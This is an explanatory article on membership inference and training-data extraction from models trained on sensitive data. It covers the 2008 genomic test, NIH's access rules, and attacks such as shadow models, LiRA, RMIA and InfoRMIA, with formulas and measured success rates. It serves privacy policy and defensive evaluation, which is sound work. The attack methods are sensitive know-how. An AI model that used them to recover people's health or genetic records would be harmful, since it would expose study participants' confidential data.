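# Training-data extraction and membership inference as reasons to restrict access to sensitive datasets

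## Sensitive datasets, trained models and the case for restricting access

Hospitals, biobanks and statistics offices hold information about people that they are not allowed to publish. Many let researchers use it as a controlled-access dataset, which only approved people may use, for approved purposes and under signed terms. But a model trained on such a dataset can reveal information about the people in it to anyone who obtains the model. Two ways of recovering this information have drawn the most attention. Membership inference shows whether a particular person's data was used in training, and training-data extraction recovers the data itself. Both serve as arguments for restricting access, but restricting access to the model is different from restricting access to the data.

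Suppose a hospital trains a model on the files of 40,000 patients to predict who will be readmitted within a month of going home. The hospital is not allowed to publish the files. A doctor at another hospital with similar patients and the same problem asks for a copy of the model. The model is a file of numbers with no names in it, and sending it seems about as risky as sending a graph.

Foresight, a British model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a chatbot predicts the next word, is a real and much larger counterpart to this case. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes a pilot that ran entirely inside a secure NHS England computing system. The records covered 57 million people, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data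 concern* (2025). They were "de-identified", meaning they lacked names and other direct identifiers, but the remaining facts in such a record can still single a person out when combined.

### What training leaves in a model

A record is one item of training data, which for the hospital means one patient's file. A model is a long calculation that turns an input (age, diagnoses, medicines) into an output (a probability of readmission), and the weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. To set the weights, the training software runs a record through the model, compares the prediction with what happened to the patient, and computes the loss, a number that is higher when the prediction is worse. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The software repeats this with other records, usually going through the whole dataset many times.

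A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a patient who did come back, the loss is about 0.1 if the model had put the chance at 90%, and about 4.6 if it had put the chance at 1%.

Most of what a model learns should be general, such as the fact that elderly patients with heart failure return more often than young ones with a broken wrist. But every correction comes from particular patients, and some of what the weights store concerns only those patients. This is called memorisation, which means storing information about a particular record beyond what general patterns would let the model predict. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts that personal data can stay "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The parameters look nothing like the original file, but someone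 may be able to extract the original information from them.

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses, and this loss is easy to measure. A low loss on a patient's file therefore suggests that the file was in the training data, although the patient may simply have been easy to predict. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an attack that only compares the loss with a fixed threshold, and counts it among the most efficient and widely used.

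A saved model file can sometimes expose training data without any attack. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports that, besides the weights, the file may contain variable names, training settings and, for some algorithms, actual training records. A nearest-neighbour model makes its prediction for a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep the training records. A support vector machine, another common method, also keeps some of them. If the hospital had used either, the file in the email would contain rows of patient data, and the researcher who trained the model might well not know.

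### Data, weights and query access

A hospital could give an outsider access to the data, the model's weights, or an interface for querying the model. Someone with the data can read the records, and someone with the weights can run and inspect the model on a private computer for as long as they like, without the hospital finding out. Query access is narrower. The user sends an input, perhaps through a web page that the hospital runs, and sees the output. The hospital can log the queries, limit their number, return a yes or no instead of a probability, or shut off access.

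In *SoK*, a survey that puts the various privacy attacks into one formal framework, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) treat the holder of a model's weights as the strongest attacker, since that person can do everything a query user can and also inspect the model's internals. A query user can sometimes narrow this gap by using enough well-chosen queries to build a working imitation of the model and then studying the imitation. NIST lists limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defences, but warns that motivated attackers with resources can get round them. Still, the hospital can withdraw query access when it notices something odd, whereas it can't take back a file it has already sent.

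### Four kinds of leak

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. How much that matters depends on how the training records were chosen. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients at its HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour has HIV. If it used the records of everyone who spent a night there last year, the same attack reveals only that the neighbour spent a night in the hospital.

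Attribute inference means using a model and known facts about a person to work out an unknown one. For example, an employer might know a worker's age, medicines and recent readmission, but not whether the file mentions alcohol dependence. The employer could run the model once with alcohol dependence and once without, then keep the version whose prediction better fits the readmission.

Property inference targets a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of a hospital's patients who inject drugs. This does not expose any individual patient, but the hospital may have good reasons to keep the figure private.

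In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce records from its training data. The readmission model is a poor target because it outputs only a probability. A model the hospital had trained to write discharge letters would be a better target, because an attacker who entered the opening words of a real letter might get the rest of it.

For each of these, what counts is the attacker's gain over a guess made without the model. If 95% of patients of a certain age have high blood pressure, anyone can "infer" it with 95% accuracy and no model at all. Salem and colleagues therefore measure an attacker's advantage:

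advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is how often the attacker would be right from prior knowledge alone. An advantage of 0 means that the model didn't help the attacker, and 1 means a perfect attack. If an attacker could guess a patient's blood pressure correctly 95% of the time without the model and 96% with it, the advantage is the gain of 0.01 divided by the largest possible gain of 0.05, or 0.2. An attacker who guesses membership correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip, also has an advantage of 0.2, although the raw success rates are very different. An average can also mislead, because an attack that does no better than chance across all patients may still work well on a few unusual ones, such as the only person in the dataset with some rare disease.

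### From leaks to restrictions

The argument from these leaks to tighter access goes in five steps:

1. Only approved people may see the data.
2. A model trained on the data can carry recoverable information about its records.
3. Anyone who gets the model, or can query it enough, may recover some of that information.
4. So the hospital should restrict who receives the model, as it restricts who sees the data.
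5. So the hospital should let fewer people train on the data, because each of them can produce such a model.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate conclusions, and they need separate evidence. Step 4 restricts the model. Step 5 restricts the data.

The evidence for restricting the model comes from past attacks, specifically how much an outsider recovered, about whom, and whether the attack required the weights or only queries. Even strong evidence of this kind does not fully establish step 4 as written, because a model that reveals a little about a few patients may not need restrictions as strict as those on all the patients' files. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, rather than presume that it is. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, whether directly or through queries,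 is insignificant for every person in the training set. The opinion does allow for degrees, since regulators may demand less testing of an internal model that only employees can reach than of one open to the public.

Restricting access to the data is different because approved researchers can already read the records, so they learn nothing new from a leaky model. The model does harm only if others gain access to it. Step 5 therefore depends on how often approved researchers accidentally or deliberately release leaky models, how often reviewers would catch them, and whether approving fewer researchers would prevent enough of these releases to justify the lost research. An attack that identified every training record would be strong evidence for step 4 but would not answer these questions.

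### Trusted research environments and the Five Safes

Many holders of health data already control access to the data separately from the release of results. They use a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computing system where approved researchers analyse confidential data and that only approved results may leave. Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) presents TREs as a break with the older practice of sending out copies of the data. Researchers instead analyse the data over a secure remote connection. Before a table or graph leaves, staff check it for anything that could identify a person. This is called output checking or disclosure control.

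Most British TREs organise their rules around a scheme that dates from 2003, when the UK's Office for National Statistics needed a way to describe its own secure laboratory. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, set it out as five questions:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the data holder trust these researchers to behave properly?
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves disclose?
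- Safe settings: how well does the facility prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe outputs: could the results give anyone away?

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. The safety of a file released for open download depends almost entirely on the data being harmless, because nobody controls who uses it or where. A TRE can hold very detailed records because its controls on the other four questions are strict. Desai and colleagues advise data holders to judge each question separately and then weigh all five together, and both parts of that advice are relevant to the five-step argument.

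Asking the questions one at a time keeps steps 4 and 5 separate. A leaky model is an unsafe output, but discovering the leak does not make the researcher less trustworthy or the project less worthwhile. Similarly, in an example from Desai and colleagues, changing the training that researchers must take does not affect whether a project is valid.

If output checking does not work for models, the data holder has to replace the lost protection, and one way is to be stricter about who gets access. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed 14 British and 6 international trusted research environments (TREs) and found that none had mature procedures for releasing models. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, explain why the old procedures fail: a model may have millions of parameters in a format that no person can read, and a dishonest researcher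 could hide whole records in it, which would be hard to do in a table. They know of no evidence that researchers have misused TREs in this way with ordinary statistical results, but they treat it as a real possibility with models. One of the controls they list is to allow only "highly trusted" researchers to do machine learning, which is roughly step 5.

Ritchie and colleagues also point out that models rarely leave a TRE compared with tables and regressions, so staff could examine each one in great detail. Another option is to keep the model inside. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets approved researchers train models within its environment but forbids them to take the models out, which applies step 4 in full and leaves very little need for step 5.

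*Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the British campaign group medConfidential, argues for much the same rule. The group says researchers can test a model where they built it and should take out only the knowledge gained, such as which patients do better on which drug. That works well for a finding that fits in a sentence. But the doctor who asked the hospital for its readmission model wanted to run it on new patients every morning, and under a rule against exporting models would have to do without it unless the hospital offered query access.

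Data holders also have reasons to restrict access that don't involve leaks from a model. In April 2026, de-identified data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, reportedly turned up for sale on commercial platforms abroad. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the episode to argue that oversight should continue after approval. UK Biobank had moved to platform-only analysis in 2024, but many research groups still held copies from before then, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. Foresight went on hold in 2025 because a joint committee of GPs' organisations said that nobody had told it that GP records collected for Covid-19 research were being used to train the model. That complaint was about permission and would have applied even if the model had memorised nothing.

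Refusing researchers also has a downside. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which argued that public bodies seldom count what society loses when they turn down a valid project. A hospital that cuts its list of approved researchers from fifty to ten can point to the forty who will never leak a model, but it will have a harder time naming the studies they would have done.

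## Membership inference from published genetic statistics, and the access rules of 2008 and 2018

In August 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had to weigh a possible leak against lost studies. The risk came from tables of averages, not from a trained model. NIH had been posting the tables on the open web, assuming that an average over a thousand people identifies none of them, and a group of geneticists had just shown that this assumption was wrong.

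The tables came from genome-wide association studies, which look for DNA letters that are more common in people with a disease (cases) than in people without it (controls). Researchers read each person's DNA at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, or markers, which are places where people commonly differ by a single letter. For each marker, they can publish an allele frequency, the share of DNA copies in a group that carry a particular letter. A person has two copies of almost every marker, so one person's frequency can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

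*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) introduced a forensic method for telling whether a sample with traces of many people's DNA contains a particular suspect's. Anyone who has a person's genotype (their DNA letters at many thousands of markers) can also use the method to tell from a study's published frequencies whether that person took part.

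### The test, marker by marker

The attacker needs the person's genotype, the study's frequencies, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each marker the attacker computes

D = |person − reference| − |person − study|

Suppose the letter A has a frequency of 0.30 in the reference population and 0.35 in the study, and one of the person's two copies is an A, for a frequency of 0.5. The person is 0.20 from the reference and 0.15 from the study, so D, the difference, is 0.05. A positive D means the person is closer to the study. Someone with no A would get −0.05 at the same marker.

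One marker proves nothing, because the extra 5% is almost certainly an accident of who happened to enrol. The attacker therefore averages D over all the markers, s of them, and divides by the uncertainty of that average:

T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

SD(D) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much D varies from marker to marker. For someone outside the study, T should be near zero and should exceed 1.64 only about one time in twenty. (Attacks on trained models make a similar comparison, with the loss in place of frequencies.)

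The averaging works because a participant pulls every frequency slightly towards their own genotype. In a study of 1,000 people, a person with one A raises a frequency of 30% by 0.2/1,000, or 0.0002. Chance differences in who enrolled move the same frequency up or down by about 0.01, fifty times as much. These chance movements mostly cancel across markers because some are towards the person's genotype and others are away from it, while the person's own pull is always towards it. If the study published 50,000 independent markers like this one, averaging would shrink the chance movement by a factor of √50,000, to about 0.000045. The pull would still be 0.0002, so T would be about 4.5, which someone outside the study would reach about four times in a million.

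Homer and colleagues simulated mixtures from the genotypes of 1,423 British people and found that 10,000 to 50,000 markers were enough to detect someone who had contributed between a tenth and a thousandth of the DNA. They then tested mixtures of real DNA in the laboratory. In mixtures of more than 40 people, including some where each person of interest supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA, they identified every contributor with no false positives. In mixtures of two people, a parent's genotype was enough to detect a son or daughter.

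Association studies often publish allele frequencies for cases and controls separately, so an attacker who holds someone's genotype can test for membership in each group. A match with the cases in a breast cancer study reveals a diagnosis, whereas the genotype alone reveals only inherited risk.

### NIH closes the summary files

NIH took the files down on Monday 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out. Until then, anyone could download summary results, including the frequencies for cases and controls and the strength of each marker's link to the disease, but only approved researchers could get individual genotypes. Afterward, researchers had to apply for the summaries too, and promise to protect them as they would individual data. According to NIH (2008), the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew summary data.

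NIH did not think anyone was in immediate danger. It knew of no case in which someone had used the method against its files, and an attacker would need at least 10,000 markers from the target's DNA, which few people outside research could measure in 2008. NIH also recognised that open summary statistics sped up the search for disease genes. It said in a policy notice, *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008), that it was acting pre-emptively because statistical methods would improve and genotyping would spread. NIH acknowledged in the notice that its decision did not cover the same kind of data in journal articles, other databases and conference talks.

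NIH took step 4 of the five-step argument when it guarded a table of statistics as closely as the underlying data. It did not take step 5, since it left the rules for getting individual genotypes unchanged. It would face the choice about step 4 again with generative models in 2025 and 2026.

Geneticists disagreed about whether the 2008 access rules were sensible. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) set out five views. Martin Bobrow thought that controlled access would be no great obstacle as long as applications did not become too onerous, and he wanted clear legal penalties for deliberately re-identifying people. He added that the test can do little harm unless a named genotype is held elsewhere, such as in a hospital or a private testing company. Bruce Weir, a biostatistician, thought the numbers confirmed that it was wise to restrict access to case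 and control frequencies.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist, objected that restrictions shut out computer scientists and other outsiders who might see what the original specialists had missed. He also doubted that signed forms prevent leaks, because the more people have access, the more likely one of them is to decide that sharing the data is right, or just convenient. Step 5 rests on similar reasoning, but Church concluded that researchers should stop promising anonymity and instead recruit people who agree to full publication and pass a test showing they understand what they are agreeing to. This could work for a new study with willing volunteers, but it doesn't protect people who have already given their DNA on a promise of confidentiality.

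### How strong the attack is

The original evaluation made the test look more accurate than it was. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, noticed that everyone Homer and colleagues had tested was in either the mixture or the reference sample. People in the reference sample look closer to the reference, so their T is negative and they can't cause a false alarm. A real attacker would mostly test people who are in neither.

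Braun and colleagues set aside 200 of the 2,287 women in a breast cancer study and treated the remaining 1,045 cases and 1,042 controls as the published groups. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, the test wrongly flagged 138 of the 200 women set aside, or 69%. It also wrongly flagged about 94% of 90 Americans of European descent and all 90 Yoruba from another collection.

Part of the trouble is that a small difference in ancestry between the person and the study participants shifts D slightly at every marker, and the test adds up these shifts along with the signal. The other problem is that people inherit neighbouring markers together, so 480,000 markers provide much less evidence than 480,000 independent ones would, and dividing by √s makes the result look much more certain than it is. With 50,000 markers spread across the genome, the false-positive rate fell to 21%, and the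 test still identified 96% of the members.

Even with a much better test, positive results would often be wrong, because most people are not in any given study. If an attacker thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the target took part, and the test catches 99% of members but wrongly flags 13% of non-members, the chance after a positive result is still below 1%. Braun and colleagues calculate that an attacker who starts from a one in three chance needs a false-positive rate of 5% to reach 90% confidence.

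The attack works very well when the attacker already knows that the target took part and wants to know in which group. Braun and colleagues put 2,083 of the 2,087 participants in the correct group, and a relative's DNA would work in place of the participant's own. So a woman who has told her friends that she gave blood for a breast cancer study, but not whether she was a patient or a healthy volunteer, is much more exposed than one who has told nobody.

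These are mostly faults of one test, and a better one might avoid them. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out what an attacker could achieve in ideal conditions. What counts is m/N, the number of independent markers divided by the number of people in the study. If the attacker knows the population's frequencies accurately, the ratio needed is

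m/N = (z₁ + z₂)²

where z₁ comes from the false-positive rate the attacker will accept and z₂ from the share of members the attacker wants to catch. For 5% false positives z₁ is 1.64, and for catching 80% of members z₂ is 0.84, so the attacker needs about 6 markers per participant. Catching 99% of members with one false positive in a million takes about 50.

The human genome has only about 50,000 independent common markers, so the attack weakens as studies grow. A study of 1,000 people that publishes statistics for all these markers has 50 markers per participant and is highly vulnerable. A study of 10,000 has 5 per participant. In Visscher and Hill's simulations of a study that size, an attacker accepting a 5% false-positive rate caught 71% of members if the population frequencies were known exactly, and about 48% if they were estimated from a reference sample of 10,000. For a study of 100,000,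 the formula gives 17%, compared with the 5% an attacker would catch by flagging 5% of people at random.

In *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues wanted to tell researchers how many markers they could publish. They used the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if the person took part and if they did not. No other test can detect more members at the same false-positive rate, so if this one cannot detect them, no other test can. A later talk, *Genomic Privacy and the Limits of Individual Detection in a Pool* (2012), recommended releasing only common, independent markers and presented a tool, SecureGenome, that selects them.

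*On Finding Needles in Genetic Haystacks* (2009), from the consumer genetics company 23andMe, reported that a study of 1,000 people could release up to 10,000 markers with little risk. The risk depends on how many false positives an attacker accepts. By Visscher and Hill's formula, with ten independent markers per participant, an attacker who accepts a 5% false positive rate would identify more than 90% of members, while one who accepts only one in a million would identify about 6%. 23andMe later limited its research partners to publishing 10,000 markers, according to the data statement in *GWAS and PheWAS of red blood cell components*. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but it protects a large study much better than a small one.

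### NIH reopens most of them

NIH loosened the rules in stages. In July 2012, it let researchers request many summary datasets with a single application, in *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data* (2012). Approval lasted a year, and researchers who did not renew it had to destroy their copies. After a workshop in 2016 and a call for comments, *Accessing Genomic Summary Results* (2017) proposed public access to the summary results of most studies.

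The replies were mixed. One researcher had already posted a cancer project's summaries on the project's own website because NIH was reluctant to host them. A patient with a rare inherited cancer wanted anyone who would study the disease to have the data. The Association of American Universities reports in *Associations Ask NIH to Clarify Policies on Genomic Data Sharing* that it and two other bodies favoured "appropriate controlled access". In the comments that NIH (2022) compiled, one member of the public complained that other countries would benefit from the work without having paid for it.

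In November 2018 NIH restored unrestricted access to the summary results of most studies. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green 2018), a statement co-written by the head of NIH's genome institute, gives the reasons. In ten years NIH had heard of nobody using summary results to match a person to a study, except researchers showing that it was possible. Over the same period journals had continued to publish summary results and other groups had built popular public collections of them, so the restriction did less and less to limit access.

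The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because an insurer or a former spouse who ran the test would have no reason to report it, and the participant would probably never find out. NIH knew of no misuse in 2008 either, but still closed the files. Since then, the benefits of open access had become clearer. Doctors can use the frequencies to interpret a patient's genetic test, and researchers can use summaries to check each other's findings. NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) also predicts that open summaries will reduce requests for individual genotypes, because some researchers will no longer need them. If that is right, restricting summaries can lead more people to access individual records.

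NIH made an exception for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. The institution that submits a study decides whether it is sensitive, and if so the summaries stay under the same controls as the genotypes. For studies already in the databases, institutions had until 1 May 2019 to object or ask for more time. If they did neither, NIH made the summaries openly available.

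NIH's case for openness relies on the attacker needing the target's genotype in advance, but *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* later described a way around this requirement. A beacon is an online service that reports whether anyone in a dataset carries a given genetic variant. The attack reconstructs participants' genomes from a beacon that isn't linked to any disease, then uses a reconstructed genome to test whether that person is in a second beacon that is. The demonstration used a first beacon of only 50 people, and the attacker has to know that the target is in it.

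Ghasemian, Gerido and Ayday (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Risks in Genomic Data Sharing*, tested the older attack on a study of 100 people drawn from openSNP, a public collection of genomes. They assumed the study had released frequencies for the markers most strongly linked to its trait. At a 5% false-positive rate, a likelihood-ratio test identified 39% of participants with 1,000 markers and 59% with 5,000, and adding more made almost no difference. Visscher and Hill's formula predicts over 90% with 1,000 independent markers. The attack probably did worse on real data in part because many of the markers carry overlapping information.

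Ghasemian and colleagues note that NIH's current policy permits releases of this kind. The results of a 100-person study of an ordinary trait would normally be open, and someone who had the right genotypes could pick out more than half of the participants and learn that they had taken part in a study of, say, height.

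## Membership inference against trained models

In the 2008 test, an attacker compared a person's genotype with a study's published averages. A trained model has no such averages. Its weights depend on all the training records at once, in a way nobody can work out by hand, and someone who can only query the model never sees them. But models usually do better on their training records than on new ones, and an attacker can try to measure that difference for a single record from the model's outputs.

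### Learning from imitations

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, considered an attacker who has someone's complete record, including the right answer, and can query the model. This attacker doesn't know how the model behaves on its training records, because the attacker doesn't know which records those are. The solution is to build imitations of the model:

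1. Collect records that resemble the training data, such as similar patients from another hospital.
2. Train several reference models on different parts of this collection, in the same way as the target model.
3. Query each reference model with records from its own training data and with others, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
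5. Query the target model with the person's record, and give the output to the classifier.

An attacker who has no records similar to the training data can sometimes invent them by starting from a random record, changing a few fields at a time and keeping the changes that make the target model more confident. Shokri and colleagues did this against a model of shopping habits they had built with Google's machine-learning service. The attack was right 90% of the time with invented records and 94% with real ones.

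They also attacked a model trained on records of inpatient stays published by Texas. They turned each record into 6,170 yes-or-no facts about the patient, the diagnosis and any injury. They then gave 10,000 of these records to Google's service, which returned a model that predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone. Half the records they tested were members (records from the training data), so random guessing would be right half the time. The attack's precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, was above 60% for most procedures, above 70% for half of them and above 85% for more than 20.

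The model predicted the procedure correctly for 66% of its training patients but only 51% of new ones. A gap like this is called overfitting, and it makes members easier to spot. Google's service gave customers no setting to reduce it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

A fixed threshold on the loss is a much simpler attack that needs no reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The model had trained on 25,000 images, and another 25,000 served as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time, which sounds like a moderate leak.

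But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should be most certain, only 48% were members. With the threshold set to allow 0.1% false positives, the attack found no members. The images with the highest loss were all non-members. So the attack was good at recognising images that had not been in the training data, but that information is rarely sensitive, since few people would mind an outsider learning that their file was not in the HIV clinic's dataset.

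The loss threshold fails because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. A decent image classifier will recognise a clear photograph of a ship it has never seen, and a readmission model will correctly predict that a healthy 30-year-old with a broken wrist will not be readmitted.

Average accuracy does not show how many people an attack exposes. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but among the hospital's 40,000 patients, the first would expose 40 people and the second nobody.

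They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises an attack over all thresholds. The AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. It has the same fault as accuracy, since more than half of its value typically comes from thresholds at which the attack flags over half of all non-members.

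### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed an attack, LiRA, that allows for how easy each record is. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it, and asks each one for its confidence p, the probability it gives to the right answer. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker first spreads them out:

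φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The values of φ from the models trained with the record roughly follow a bell curve, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in. The values from the models trained without it follow another, with μ_out and σ²_out. The attacker then queries the target model, computes its φ for the same record, and compares how likely each curve makes that value:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

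Here N is the height of the bell curve at φ. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker calls the record a member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, at a given false-positive rate, no test can correctly identify a larger share of members than one based on the full likelihood ratio of the two cases. LiRA approximates that ratio using a single number from each model.

Suppose an unusual patient was unexpectedly readmitted to the hospital. Reference models trained with this patient's file have an average φ of 3, a confidence of about 95%, and those trained without it have an average of 0, or 50%. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model gives the right answer a confidence of 93%, φ is 2.6 and Λ is about 26, which is strong evidence of membership. For a second patient, whose outcome is easy to predict, the two averages are 4.0 and 3.8, with the same standard deviation.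 The hospital's model is 98% confident, so φ is 3.9 and Λ is almost exactly 1, which is no evidence either way. A loss threshold would rank the second patient as the more likely member, because the model is more confident about that patient.

With 256 reference models, LiRA found far more members than older attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives Carlini and colleagues' results on the ten-category photographs and on a harder 100-category set, where the model overfits much more.

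| Attack | Accuracy, 10 categories | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy, 100 categories | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on imitations | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA looks like a small improvement if judged only by accuracy. The simple threshold is 78% accurate on the harder photographs but cannot confidently identify a single member.

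Each of these image models took about six minutes to train, so 256 of them take roughly a day on the same equipment. The attacker can reuse the same reference models for every record, as long as each record was in the training data of half of them. To avoid training new models for each new record, Carlini and colleagues propose a version that uses only models trained without the record and measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if it had also been trained without it. They found this version almost as strong as the full attack. But when Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) ran the published code in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, it did much worse than reported.

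### Getting by with fewer reference models

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed their own attack, RMIA, for an attacker who can afford only a few reference models. It compares the record with other records from the same population:

score(x) = share of other records z for which [p(x|θ) / p(x)] / [p(z|θ) / p(z)] ≥ γ

The target model is θ, and p(x|θ) is its confidence in the right answer for record x. The average confidence of the reference models is p(x), so the first ratio is the target model's gain over them. The second ratio is the same gain for z, a random record that probably wasn't in the training data, and γ is a threshold of at least 1. Suppose the hospital's model assigns a 93% probability to a patient's actual outcome and the reference models average 60%, for a gain of 1.55. If only 1% of other patients have a gain that large, the patient scores 0.99 with γ set to 1.

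With one reference model and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 1.2% of members in the ten-category photographs, and the version of LiRA that needs less computation found 0.5%. With four models, RMIA found 2.9% and full LiRA found 1.4%. RMIA's lead was narrower with 254 models, at 4.3% to 3.4%. Against a model trained on about 20 times as many images, RMIA with four reference models found only 0.45%.

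Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, point out that RMIA's score is a count and so can only move in steps. With 1,000 comparison records there are 1,001 possible scores, and members can tie with non-members at the top. Their attack, InfoRMIA, uses a continuous score:

score(x) = log(p(x|θ) / p(x)) + D

D measures how much the target model's probabilities for the comparison records differ from those of the reference models. An attacker who tests many records against one model gets the same D each time, so the ranking of those records depends only on the first term, the target model's gain on the record.

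In Tao and Shokri's tests on images, shopping records and news text, InfoRMIA did at least as well as both RMIA and LiRA. Using four reference models and allowing 0.1% false positives, it found 5.8% of members in the ten-category photographs, against 0.1% for LiRA and none for RMIA. RMIA's zero is odd given Zarifzadeh and colleagues' figures, though the set-ups differ. For example, Tao and Shokri used no altered copies of the images. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the existing attacks under common conditions and found that their success depends heavily on the attacker's assumed knowledge and on how success is measured. A hospital would therefore be unwise to conclude that its model is safe because one attack failed.

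### How certain a flag makes the attacker

Even with a low false-positive rate, the reliability of a flag depends on how likely the person was to be in the data in the first place, as with the genetic test. This is true, for example, of an attack that finds 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members.

If half the candidates are members, then out of 2,000 candidates the attack flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 1 of the 1,000 non-members. A flag is right 50 times out of 51, or about 98% of the time. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, then a million candidates include 1,000 members, of whom the attack again flags 50. But it also flags 999 of the 999,000 others. Now a flag is right about 5% of the time. The general formula, where π is the share of candidates who are members, is

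certainty = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

with TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. At one in ten, the same attack gives 85%, and at one in a hundred 34%.

In every case, a flag multiplies the odds that a person's record was in the training data by 50, the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. An attacker who already had good reason to suspect someone was included becomes nearly certain, while one who picked a name at random has only a weak lead. Because the attack misses 95% of members, the attacker learns almost nothing when someone isn't flagged.

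### Language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. It assigns a probability to every token, so an attacker who can see these probabilities can compute the model's loss on any passage. But strong attacks need reference models that imitate the target, and training even one imitation of a large language model costs too much for most researchers. Earlier studies therefore used weak attacks on large models or strong attacks on very small ones.

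Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on over 20 billion tokens of web text. They then used LiRA to attack models of the same kind. In a normal training run, where a model reads each passage once and larger models are trained on more text, the highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million weights. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

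The attack's AUC got much above 0.7 only when the models were trained in less usual ways. For a model trained for ten passes over its training set, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. The attack also did better on larger models when the amount of training text was held fixed.

Decisions about individual passages were also unreliable. Retraining the same kind of model with a different random order could change a passage's classification from "member" to "non-member", and many decisions were no better than a coin flip. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 passages that LiRA scored as most likely to be members were members, where chance would have given about 500. Identifying these 713 as likely members did not make them practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken roughly 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

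These results conflict with several studies that reported an AUC of around 0.8 on large language models. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to how those studies chose their passages. The researchers did not have the models' training data, so they treated text published before a model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members. Later text mentions newer events and products, so an attack can separate the two groups by date and appear to detect membership. When researchers drew both groups at random from the same source, the attacks they tried often did little better than guessing. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise attribute most apparent successes on language models to badly designed tests with shortcuts of this kind.

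The 2008 genetic test had a similar problem with people whose ancestry differed from the study participants'. A hospital could make the same mistake when testing its own model, for example by using last year's patients as members and this year's as non-members after a change in how doctors code diagnoses. It can avoid this by setting aside a random part of the data before training.

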